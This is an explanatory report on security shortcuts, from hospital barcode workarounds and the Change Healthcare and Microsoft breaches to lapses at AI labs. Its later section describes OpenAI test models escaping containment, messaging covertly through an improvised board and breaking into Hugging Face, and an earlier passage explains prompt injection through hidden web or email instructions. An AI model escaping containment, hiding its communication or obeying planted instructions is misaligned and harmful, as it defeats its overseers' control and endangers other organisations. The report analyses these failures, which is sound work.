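The theories so far concern individual choices, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a whole organisation can stop noticing that it has a choice to make. She coined the term normalisation of deviance for the process by which people come to accept departing from a rule because nothing bad has happened yet. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, and because those flights had landed safely, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. A seal failed during a launch on a cold morning in January 1986, and seven astronauts died.

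A run without breaches is weak evidence that a shortcut is safe. Suppose a shortcut has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a breach each time. A team that takes it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no breach. If the risk were one in a million, that chance would be 99.9%. A clean record therefore barely helps the team tell its shortcut from one that is a hundred times safer, though it will probably feel reassuring. Kirlappos and his colleagues heard staff justify the shared passwords and unencrypted drives this way, saying they had done it many times without trouble, so it couldn't be that bad.

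The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI products. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it isn't. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email, and a model that reads them may follow them. Companies still let models take consequential actions based on such text. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they gradually become less careful or drop human review. Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

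Stanley (2025), in *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, predicts something similar for individual users. Some American police officers use language models to draft reports from body-camera recordings, and the main vendor tells them to check every draft. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, expects many officers not to, because the drafts are wrong rarely enough to make people complacent and careful checking uses up much of the time the product was supposed to save. If supervisors start to expect faster reports, officers will have even less time to check. Effort, incentives and a good track record could explain these skipped checks even if no officer misjudged his own willpower.

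Rehberger and Stanley offer arguments and examples, not measurements. Normalisation is also easy to diagnose after a disaster, when earlier compromises look like steps towards the disaster. OpenAI's employees reportedly warned about security lapses for years, but warnings can go unheeded because standards have drifted or because managers never thought the precautions worthwhile.

### Telling the explanations apart

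The theories overlap, and several could be true of the same engineer, but they make some different predictions and suggest different remedies.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint bias | Calm people expect fewer lapses than they go on to have, and the most confident refuse precautions | Remove the temptation in advance |
| Unworkable rules and poor communication | People comply when they can see the threat and the rule fits their work | Design rules with the staff who must follow them, and explain the threats |
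| Compliance budget | Less effort restores compliance, and a new rule weakens compliance with old ones | Cut, merge or automate steps |
| Rational rejection | People skip steps that cost them more than they gain, and can predict that they will | Drop poor rules, and give workers a stake in the good ones |
| Present bias | People agree to do a step later, then postpone it again | Automatic updates, fixed dates and binding commitments |
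| Normalisation of deviance | Whole teams drift slowly after long periods without harm | Checks by outsiders, who have not got used to the practice |

Making a step easier won't by itself show which theory is right. If the engineer could grant her colleague access in ten seconds, the compliance budget predicts that she would stop pasting keys. Restraint bias predicts the same, because an easy legitimate route would leave her little temptation to resist.

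It would have been more informative to ask her in the spring what she would do if a job failed at night and the only person who could sign the form was asleep. If she had said she would paste the key, she would have predicted her own behaviour correctly, and the problem would be the form. If she had sincerely said she would wait until morning, she would have been wrong about herself. That mistake would be restraint bias only if she had overestimated her self-control, and she might just have failed to foresee how urgent the job would be.

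There is a little evidence on whether people describe their own security behaviour accurately. A study of software updates, listed in the CPS-VO research library, compared how quickly people said they updated with how quickly they did. The two mostly rose and fell together, but the survey answers became unreliable when they depended on small details in the wording of a message. This is weak evidence against the idea that people have no insight into their security habits. But answers can track behaviour closely and still be consistently too optimistic, for example if everyone who claims to update within a day takes three. The study also doesn't show whether forecasts people make when calm stay accurate when a deadline arrives.

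Someone who overrates her ability to spot phishing sites has misjudged a skill rather than her control over an impulse, so her error is different from restraint bias. She might turn down a precaution for much the same reason as an overconfident smoker does. Training could in principle improve her ability to spot fake sites, but it would not obviously make her less impatient. The skill is also hard to measure. Herley cites research by Anandpara and colleagues, who found that many phishing "IQ tests" measured how fearful people were rather than whether they could tell real sites from fake ones.

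None of these studies compared employees' calm predictions about their own shortcuts with what they did under a deadline. Nor did any test whether the employees most confident in their self-discipline ask for the most access or decline the most safeguards, the closest equivalent to the smokers who held the cigarette. Testing the normalisation account would instead require following whole teams for years and counting their departures from the rules before anything went wrong.

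Testing people's forecasts would not be very difficult. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, built a simulated bank account in which people chose whether to use two-factor authentication, knowing the risk that the account would be hacked. Researchers could ask participants beforehand how often they would use it, then randomly give some of them a deadline and vary how long the login takes. If people lapse about as often as they forecast, and less often when the login is quick, restraint bias would explain little of their behaviour. If the deadline makes them lapse far more than they forecast, even though they knew about the deadline and the login time when forecasting, that would be the first direct support for restraint bias in security.

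## What happened when convenience beat security in hospitals, companies and government?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the best available evidence is what people have done at work. Four cases are unusually well documented. Hospital staff bypassed barcode scanners and logins, a payments company left a remote login protected only by a password, Microsoft did the same with an old test account, and American officials discussed air strikes on a messaging app. The cases differ in how much effort it would have taken to follow the rule, and in whether anyone can identify a person who decided not to follow it.

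### Barcodes and passwords in hospitals

Many hospitals require nurses to scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. The computer checks the patient, drug, dose, route and time, and sounds an alarm if something doesn't match. This is a patient-safety check, not a security control, but nurses get round it much as office workers get round password rules.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of computer logs. They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they recorded a dose as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they changed a step or added one. For example, some nurses stuck a copy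 of the patient's barcode to a doorframe or supply cupboard and scanned that. Others wore copies of several patients' barcodes on their sleeve and scanned those.

A spare barcode on the doorframe defeats the purpose of the check, because the scanner matches the medicine to the patient named on the barcode without confirming who is in the bed. A nurse carrying several patients' medicines on one trip can also scan one patient's wristband and then give that patient someone else's tablets.

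Following the rule was often a lot of work. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, or had to stay in the corridor to be plugged in. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some medicines wouldn't scan because their barcodes were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them. Nurses sometimes had to wake a patient to scan, or delay an urgent drug while they found a working battery.

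Koppel and his colleagues listed 31 probable causes of workarounds: 12 organisational, 11 technological, three related to the task, three to the surroundings and two to the patient. Organisational and technological causes each contributed to all 15 types of workaround. Some causes, such as not knowing the policy, lead to mistakes rather than shortcuts.

The logs came from four of the hospitals. Nurses there overrode the system for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of required patient scans. They had to give a reason each time, and for about three-quarters of the 31,772 medication overrides they reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan. They attributed another 5,062 to a missing or damaged barcode, and only 35 to the normal procedure being slower or harder than the alternative.

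Faulty equipment accounts for nearly all the overrides in these figures, but nurses may have preferred to blame the equipment, as office workers may prefer to blame the rules. Koppel and colleagues warn that the reasons are only staff explanations and don't measure how common each workaround was. The logs would also miss some workarounds, because the computer records a scan of the barcode on the doorframe as a proper one.

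The study did not measure harm to patients, but alerts from a later year at the same four hospitals give some indication of the risk. That year, staff apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient, or nearly four for every 1,000 checks. If the month's medication overrides hid mismatches at the same rate, they would have hidden roughly 120. Nurses would have caught some of these by eye, and others would have been harmless.

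Hospital committees routinely discussed the workarounds, and the companies that sold the scanners knew about many of them. The problems also seem to have outlasted the early equipment. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review, describes many of the same obstacles, including unusable wristbands, poor network connections and interruptions.

Koppel, Smith and colleagues found similar behaviour with computer logins in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), which drew on interviews and observations with hundreds of medical workers and on interviews with 19 security and IT specialists. Hospitals generally want each person to log in under their own name and log out when they leave. One doctor's dictation system logged him out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an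 hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging back in, which would be nearly 90 logins.

Hospital staff found many ways around computer security. They taped shared passwords to medical devices. At one hospital, they put foam cups over the sensors that detected when someone had walked away. At another, medical teams expected their most junior member to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard so that the computers wouldn't log them out. One software vendor handed out stickers for staff to write their username and password on and stick to the monitor.

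Some of these habits caused harm. A hospital technician used a doctor's PIN to create fake reports, and doctors ordered medicines for the wrong patient on computers left logged in. But the rules could also get in the way of care. A nurse dressed for surgery who found that she was still logged in elsewhere had to take off her sterile gown or shout for a colleague to log her out.

The login study describes dozens of workarounds but doesn't count them by type or cause. It drew partly on medical discussion lists, where people may be more likely to post striking stories, so it can't show how common the workarounds are.

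Restraint bias is a poor explanation for most of these workarounds. Someone who covers a sensor with a cup in the morning knows that she won't want to log in again in the afternoon. Staff like her chose to get round the control, but they worked in hospitals where, according to Koppel and his colleagues, staff often taught newcomers that workarounds were correct practice.

### Change Healthcare's remote login

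Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It handles 15 billion medical claims a year, nearly 40% of the total, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest health insurer in the US, bought it in late 2022.

On 12 February 2024, criminals used compromised credentials to log in to a portal for remote access to Change's computers, which did not require multi-factor authentication. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the intruders then moved through Change's systems and copied data. Nine days after logging in, they launched ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so attackers can demand payment to unlock them.

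Witty testified that UnitedHealth's policy was to have multi-factor authentication on systems that outsiders could reach. On the same day, he told a House committee that some older technologies might have other security controls instead. Ron Wyden, then chair of the Senate Finance Committee, quoted both statements in a letter to regulators (Senate Finance Committee, 2024). He took them to mean that UnitedHealth had apparently decided to waive its policy for servers running older software.

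Witty's explanation was vaguer. He said Change was an older company whose technology UnitedHealth had been upgrading since taking it over, and that "for some reason" this server did not have the protection. UnitedHealth was still investigating why.

It is therefore unclear whether anyone took a shortcut. A manager may have knowingly approved an exception to the rule because adding a second login step to old software was a nuisance, or the server may have been overlooked after the merger. No public record shows what the fix would have cost.

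Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that Change's own experts had publicly recommended multi-factor authentication in 2022. It treats the breach as an example of what can happen when staff lack the discipline to enforce such advice. But the people who wrote the advice probably did not run the portal, and a company can fail to use a safeguard it recommends without any one employee falling short of their own intentions.

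Wyden blamed UnitedHealth's leadership. He noted that the company's head of security had never held a full-time security job before his appointment in June 2023, and that the board had little relevant expertise. He also argued that access to one server should not have been enough to force the company to rebuild its systems from scratch. Wyden was calling for an investigation and was not neutral, but this last point seems right. The missing login step explains how the criminals got in, but not how they got so far or why some services stayed down for more than two months.

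Later in 2024 Wyden was still asking whether anyone had ever audited the server, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Demands Copies of Independent Audit Reports, Answers from UnitedHealth* (2024). By August 2026 two shareholder groups had sued, alleging that the company ignored the lapses that led to the attack, according to Hughes (2026) in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*. Claims Journal's *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses* (2026) describes the suit as aimed at board members, who allegedly ignored a range of risks for years. These are only allegations so far, but if the shareholders can prove them, the breach would look much more like a choice by the people in charge.

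After the breach, patients reportedly couldn't collect prescriptions, and some medical practices took out loans or closed. UnitedHealth lent or advanced more than $6.5 billion to keep providers going. It also paid the criminals $22 million in bitcoin, though Witty could not promise that they hadn't kept copies of the data. He guessed that the breach affected perhaps a third of Americans. The US health department's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* gives the latest count, which Change reported in July 2025, as about 192.7 million people, more than half the population.

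UnitedHealth expected the attack to cut its 2024 profit by as much as $1.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* (2024). Even if protecting the portal had cost $1 million a year, which is probably far too high, it would have been worth it to the company alone if it cut the yearly chance of such a loss by more than one in 1,600. Workers who skip a step may be sensibly saving their own time, but it is hard to defend the company in the same way. It seems more likely that the company neglected the safeguard than that it carefully decided the safeguard wasn't worth the money.

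### Microsoft's old test account

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers had been reading some of its senior leaders' email. The company calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US government has linked it to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Microsoft's security team explained the intrusion in posts that month. In late November 2023 the hackers tried common passwords against a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid detection. One password worked on an old account that was in a test environment and had no multi-factor authentication.

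From the test account, the hackers reached an old test application that still had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They used the application to give themselves permission to read employees' mailboxes, including those of people in the security and legal teams, partly to find out what Microsoft knew about them.

Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January, about seven weeks after it began. In March the company reported that the hackers were using information from the stolen emails to access some of its source code and internal systems. Some of the emails contained credentials that customers had shared with Microsoft, again because messages were an easy way to pass them on.

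Microsoft said that if the same team set up the test environment today, company policy would require multi-factor authentication. The rule may therefore have been newer than the account, in which case the lapse was that nobody applied it retroactively. Microsoft also promised to bring its older systems up to current standards even where this might disrupt business processes, which suggests it had been avoiding that disruption. Adding a login step or removing an application's access can break something that still depends on it, and the people who remember how an old system works may have left.

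The breach required both an account without a second login step and an application with standing access, meaning access that stays open whether or not anyone is using it. Each resulted from a decision or a failure to decide, but Microsoft did not say who was responsible or whether anyone had considered shutting down the account or the application. Without that information, the breach can't be blamed on any particular person's self-control. It looks like neglect by an organisation with many old systems.

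A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigated an earlier intrusion at Microsoft by different hackers, and its findings offer some support for this. In its 2024 report, the panel blamed a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management. The panel wasn't judging the test account, but a company with that culture would be likely to leave such accounts in place.

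### Strike times on Signal

In March 2025 Michael Waltz, President Trump's national security adviser at the time, set up a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, where senior officials discussed air strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. He also added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, apparently by accident. On 15 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted the times of strikes that had not yet happened. The chat became public when Goldberg wrote about it.

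Adding Goldberg was an accident rather than a shortcut, but using Signal was deliberate. Defense Department rules forbid staff from doing official business on personal phones and from sending non-public information through unapproved messaging apps. The department's inspector general found in a December 2025 report that Hegseth had done both. He had sent the number of crewed aircraft and the times they would strike, two to four hours in advance.

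Following the rule would have been inconvenient. Classified messages have to go through government systems, often in secure rooms, while a group chat reaches a dozen busy people wherever they are.

The strikes went ahead, and there is no evidence that the Houthis saw the messages. The inspector general concluded that if the Houthis had seen them, they might have been able to avoid the strikes or counter the American forces, which could have endangered the pilots.

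Hegseth declined to be interviewed but replied in writing that he had the authority to declassify information and had shared no details that would endanger troops or the mission. The inspector general agreed that Hegseth could decide what was classified. But the findings about the phone and the app did not depend on whether the information was classified, so the report was not the "total exoneration" a Pentagon spokesman called it.

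Other officials defended the chat. CIA director John Ratcliffe told senators that the agency had put Signal on his work computer soon after he took the job, and that officials could use it to coordinate their work. Waltz took responsibility for setting up the group.

Hegseth's choice to post the strike times was more clearly one person's decision than anything in the Microsoft or Change Healthcare cases. But other senior officials were using the chat, and nobody objected in the messages that *The Atlantic* published. In a companion report, the inspector general treated the use of unapproved messaging apps as a department-wide problem.

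This is also the case where restraint bias is most plausible. The day before the strikes, Waltz told the group that they would find a document in their classified inboxes, which suggests that the officials meant to keep sensitive material off Signal. If so, they may have trusted themselves to use a convenient app only for coordination, then failed to keep to that limit once events were moving quickly.

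However, this is a guess about what they were thinking. Hegseth has never said that he meant to hold back and failed. He says he judged that the details were safe to share. If so, he disagreed about the risk or about whether the rule applied to him, rather than failing to restrain himself.

### What the four cases have in common

The burden of following the rules best explains the hospital workarounds. Neglect is the most likely explanation at Microsoft and Change Healthcare, though someone at Change may have approved an exception. Only the Signal chat fits restraint bias at all well, and restraint bias isn't needed to explain it.

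This is weaker evidence against restraint bias than it might seem, because none of these investigations was designed to find out what people had expected of themselves beforehand. Congress asked Witty why the server lacked a safeguard, but nobody asked the engineers who ran it whether they had once been sure they would add one.

Hindsight makes the lapses look more obvious than they were. Suppose a company has 2,000 old systems without some safeguard, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. The company has about an 18% chance of a disaster each year. When one happens, investigators will wonder how anyone could have left that system unprotected. Beforehand, it looked like the other 1,999, and fixing it alone would have barely reduced the company's overall risk.

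That doesn't excuse the company. If a disaster costs $1.6 billion, as it may have cost UnitedHealth, each unprotected system carries an expected loss of $160,000 a year. Any fix that removes the risk for less than that is worth making, even if nobody knows which system will fail. It would be fairer to criticise the company for tolerating the whole backlog than for failing to spot this one server.

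The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Microsoft and Change Healthcare are on the list because intruders got in, and the Signal chat is there because a journalist was in it. The list leaves out companies that had similar gaps but no breach to bring them to public attention.

There are good technical reasons to think that multi-factor authentication helps, but a list of disasters isn't enough to measure by how much. Suppose ten of 1,000 companies suffer a serious breach in a year, and nine of those ten had a remote login without multi-factor authentication. If 500 of the 1,000 companies had such a login, they were nine times as likely to be breached as the rest (nine in 500 against one in 500). If 900 had one, they were no more likely to be breached than the rest (nine in 900 against one in 100). The list of breached companies would be the same in both cases.

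Selection may also distort the comparison between individuals and organisations. Congress summons the chief executive to ask about policy when a breach affects half the country, but if an engineer pastes a key into a chat and someone notices in time, her manager probably has a quiet word with her and nobody writes a report. Public records will therefore overrepresent failures by organisations relative to failures by individuals, whom restraint bias is supposed to describe.

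The barcode study is the least affected by this, because Koppel and his colleagues watched ordinary shifts instead of starting from a disaster. The nurses knew someone was watching, which if anything should have made them more careful, but they still had 15 ways of getting round the scanner. The researchers traced most of these to things the hospital could have fixed.

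## What security shortcuts have been documented at AI companies?

The evidence of security shortcuts at AI companies comes from employees who talked to journalists, a criminal complaint, OpenAI's own account of a breach, and outsiders who came across data that a company had left open. Most of it concerns OpenAI. Nobody has shadowed staff at an AI lab the way Koppel and his colleagues shadowed nurses.

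Much of it also describes management choices rather than shortcuts. A management choice is made by people with authority over how the company works. It may be unwise without breaking any rule, and an employee who follows it hasn't knowingly departed from a secure practice.

### Who can see what at OpenAI

Five people told Reuters for a November 2026 report, carried by AsiaOne, that some OpenAI employees began warning about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees took their concerns to top executives and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

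Many of the complaints were about how much people inside OpenAI could see. The company kept most of its code in a single shared repository (a monorepo), so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

Management chose to give engineers this access, so an engineer who reads the code isn't breaking a rule. There are also good reasons for the choice. An engineer can fix a fault in another team's code without waiting for approval. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that a monorepo makes it easier to work across a whole codebase, but doesn't isolate projects as separate repositories do.

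To see how much risk that convenience can add, suppose a lab has 1,000 engineers and 40 projects, each engineer needs two projects, and each engineer's account has a 0.1% chance of being hijacked in a given year. If everyone can read everything, any hijacked account exposes all 40 projects, and there is about a 63% chance of this happening at least once in the year. If engineers can read only the projects they need, about 50 people can open each one, and the yearly chance that an intruder reaches a given project falls to about 5%. But if each engineer then has to make five access requests a year and each wastes an hour, the lab loses 5,000 hours. The added security might well be worth that time, but the engineers would notice the delays long before they noticed the benefit.

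A shortcut can also become riskier without any change at the company. Reuters's sources said the monorepo was so complicated that it may have deterred some attackers. AI agents can now sift through that much material, so a repository that was tolerably safe in 2021 because it was hard to navigate may not be safe in 2026.

Plumb reports that researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, took less than 72 hours to get from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to its internal monorepo. They used Anthropic's Claude models and got in through an account that an employee had connected to the code. They proposed one harmless change and stopped, without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go. They called the possible reach "huge" because employees can connect the same accounts to Slack and email.

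This supports the employees' claim that getting in was fairly easy, at least for skilled people with good AI tools. The software flaws that let Hacktron in were presumably mistakes, but how much an intruder could reach afterwards depended on choices about access.

OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the monorepo lacks some of the company's code and the critical details of its models, including the weights. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, so some of the complaints may be out of date. The reply is less reassuring about research insights, which are harder to restrict than weights. Hacktron's researchers didn't look through the monorepo, so they don't know how much of value it still holds.

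*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes an earlier theft from the company. In early 2023, a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI's head of security responded that the company had been investing in security since years before ChatGPT. His or her response and the warnings could both be true, because a company can spend a lot on security and still give its staff access to too much information.

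The five people are anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms. But OpenAI's reported response described its security programme and didn't deny that anyone had complained. One of the five also said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure. This suggests OpenAI thought its defences needed work, though the move came after the July breach and may have been a response to it.

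### The recorder behind the television

In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI personnel found the device around 30 September in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, but cameras had recorded him near it on several dates.

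Alfozan has not been convicted of anything. In November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer wrote in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. Prosecutors objected that the lawyer seemed to assume their investigation was over. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they have since asked a judge to send him back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia.

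If the allegation is true, a malicious insider planted the recorder, so the case is neither a shortcut nor a mistake. It is relevant here because the court filings also allege that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and to work out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters does not report that he had to get round any control to do this. If he didn't, the breadth of the tool's access was a management choice, much like the shared repository. A search tool that can read everything saves honest employees a great deal of time, but it would also help a spy find sensitive documents quickly.

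Several former employees told Reuters that news of the recorder didn't surprise them. This is weak evidence, since few people who have complained about security for years would be surprised by a spying charge. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, however, said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". Finding a hidden recorder within about two days is fairly impressive, but it is a single example.

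### The answer about release dates

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the July breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Business Standard's partial reprint of the article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security protocols.

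The executives did answer the warning, although the Times wrote that they ignored it. They were told about a risk, weighed it against a release date and kept to the date. This is the clearest management choice of all the OpenAI cases. Restraint bias has very little to do with it, because the decision doesn't require anyone to have misjudged their own willpower. The executives may have misjudged the risk, or judged it correctly and accepted it.

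For a story about internal decisions, the evidence is fairly strong, because the Times saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. It is also unclear how unusual the warning was. Executives at a large AI company probably receive many worried emails, and newspapers have little reason to report the ones that turned out to be wrong.

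*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, reports employees as saying that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. If that is right, one of the people making security decisions was also responsible for the whole company's progress. That isn't necessarily bad, because someone has to weigh security against progress, and a security chief with no stake in the product might block everything.

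In the same summary, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts at once when outside researchers report a flaw. He accepted that it needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some AI development. But the outside researchers told the Times that they had found ways to see employees' internal communications, the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Neither side seems to have published dated correspondence that would show who is right.

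### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped the systems meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the breach, published in August, shows that people at the company had seen several warning signs before the break-in and that the tests continued.

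| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or decided |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices models exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff look into it and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an internal service fails, the company opens a security incident, closes some holes and later rebuilds the service |
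| About 8 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 10–13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads the company to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds that its own models were responsible, and says so publicly |

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the staff on call traced the June alert to models using an improvised message board to move through the network, but still decided that the test didn't need to stop. The employees who had complained about poor monitoring were therefore only partly right about the problem, because the monitoring worked that day. A better alarm would not have helped unless someone had also been willing to stop the test.

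There is little evidence that the on-call staff were in the same position as the tired engineer with her key. 27 June was a Saturday and the service failed on the Fourth of July, but OpenAI has not said that anyone was tired, short-handed or under pressure that weekend, or that anyone broke a rule by letting the test run. Without a rule that said when to stop, letting it run was a judgement call, not a shortcut. It looks like a mistake now but may not have then. If staff see 200 unusual alerts a year and only one comes before a serious breach, someone who always lets the test run will be right 99.5% of the time.

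The decision on 5 July is harder to excuse, because the leaders made repairs and let the tests restart apparently without information that at least two groups of their colleagues already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Yet one team had seen the models using it in late May, and the on-call staff had traced an alert to it eight days before the decision. This could have happened without anyone cutting a corner, if nobody had the job of putting the reports together.

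Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, it was apparently still unaware that it was the attacker. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. That phrase is fair to the on-call staff but a bit generous to the company, since two employees had warned beforehand about the monitoring of these tests.

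OpenAI also ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it puts on its public products, to find out what the models could do and therefore what protection the released versions would need. A model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks, so there was a reason to relax the restrictions on the models' answers, but not obviously a reason to monitor or contain them less. An OpenAI staffer told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that the company carefully monitored models working on its internal coding platform, but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

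Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a similar criticism of the test environment's isolation. The models could connect to a service for downloading software, so in her view the environment was never truly sealed. She used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, where engineers often cut the physical connection to the internet. Doing the same at OpenAI would have made the tests more work to run, because someone would have had to supply all the software in advance. The company chose the more convenient option, a partial connection, for everyone running the tests.

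The staffer also told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and that it always tried to patch the holes. That sounds a lot like the normalisation of deviance, because each escape did little harm, the company fixed that hole, and the tests went on. But this is one anonymous person's remark, and patching each hole is better than leaving it open.

So the breach followed from several management choices (the speed of the tests, the weak monitoring and the partial connection), at least one judgement that turned out badly, and a failure to pass on information. In its account, OpenAI doesn't identify anyone who knowingly broke a security rule to save time. Perhaps nobody did, or the company had few rules about when to halt a test. It might also prefer not to single out staff publicly while state attorneys general are asking questions.

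### Can a lab afford to slow down?

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. He said moving fast matters more to them than being secure even from America's greatest adversaries. If he is right, replacing the executives would change little, since their successors would face the same competition.

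This is the opinion of someone who had left, and he cited no particular decision as evidence. It does fit the reply about release dates and what some employees concluded after speaking to management. But the "can't" is doubtful, because after July OpenAI delayed its Astra model, slowed some development and moved engineers onto security. It could evidently accept some delay once the breach had made the alternative look worse. It would be more accurate to say that leaders won't give up speed for security until something goes wrong.

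Competition also gives labs some reason to adopt security controls, because a lab loses some of its lead when its work is stolen. Suppose a set of controls slows a lab by 2%, or about one week a year, and halves a 10% annual chance of a theft that would give a rival six months' worth of progress. On average, the controls save 1.3 weeks of lead a year and lose one, so even a lab that cares only about winning should adopt them. If the original chance of theft is 5%, they save only about 0.65 weeks, and such a lab should not adopt them.

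These numbers are made up, and an outsider can't say which case is closer to the truth. The executives may not know either. They notice a missed release date at once, but may never learn that an idea was stolen, which probably tilts their decisions towards speed. The calculation also leaves out losses to others, such as a government that fears a foreign rival will get the technology, or a company whose servers a lab's models break into. The lab has too little at stake in these losses, just as a worker has too little at stake in her firm's.

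### Open databases, published keys and public drafts

The other cases are accidental exposures, and all of them left data or access where outsiders could find it.

In the oldest of these cases, reported by the security company Wiz in September 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers had put a link in a public GitHub repository so that people could download open-source training data. The link gave access to their entire storage account instead of only those files. It exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including passwords, more than 30,000 internal messages, and backups of two employees' computers. Anyone with the link could also have changed or deleted files. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it, and said the link had exposed no customer data.

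Sharing the whole account was surely a mistake, because nobody would knowingly publish a colleague's passwords to save a few minutes. The link's lifespan is more suspicious. Someone created the link in 2020 with an expiry date in 2021, and later extended it to 2051, which saved having to renew it. If that person knew that links should be short-lived, the extension was a security shortcut. If they also trusted themselves to remember to close the link when the project ended, they might have shown the kind of overconfidence that restraint bias describes. But nobody has published what they knew or intended, so this is a guess.

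In January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming famous, the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys, and an intruder could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. The public evidence doesn't show whether this was a shortcut. An engineer might have left the password off to get the service running, meaning to add it later, or might have forgotten it.

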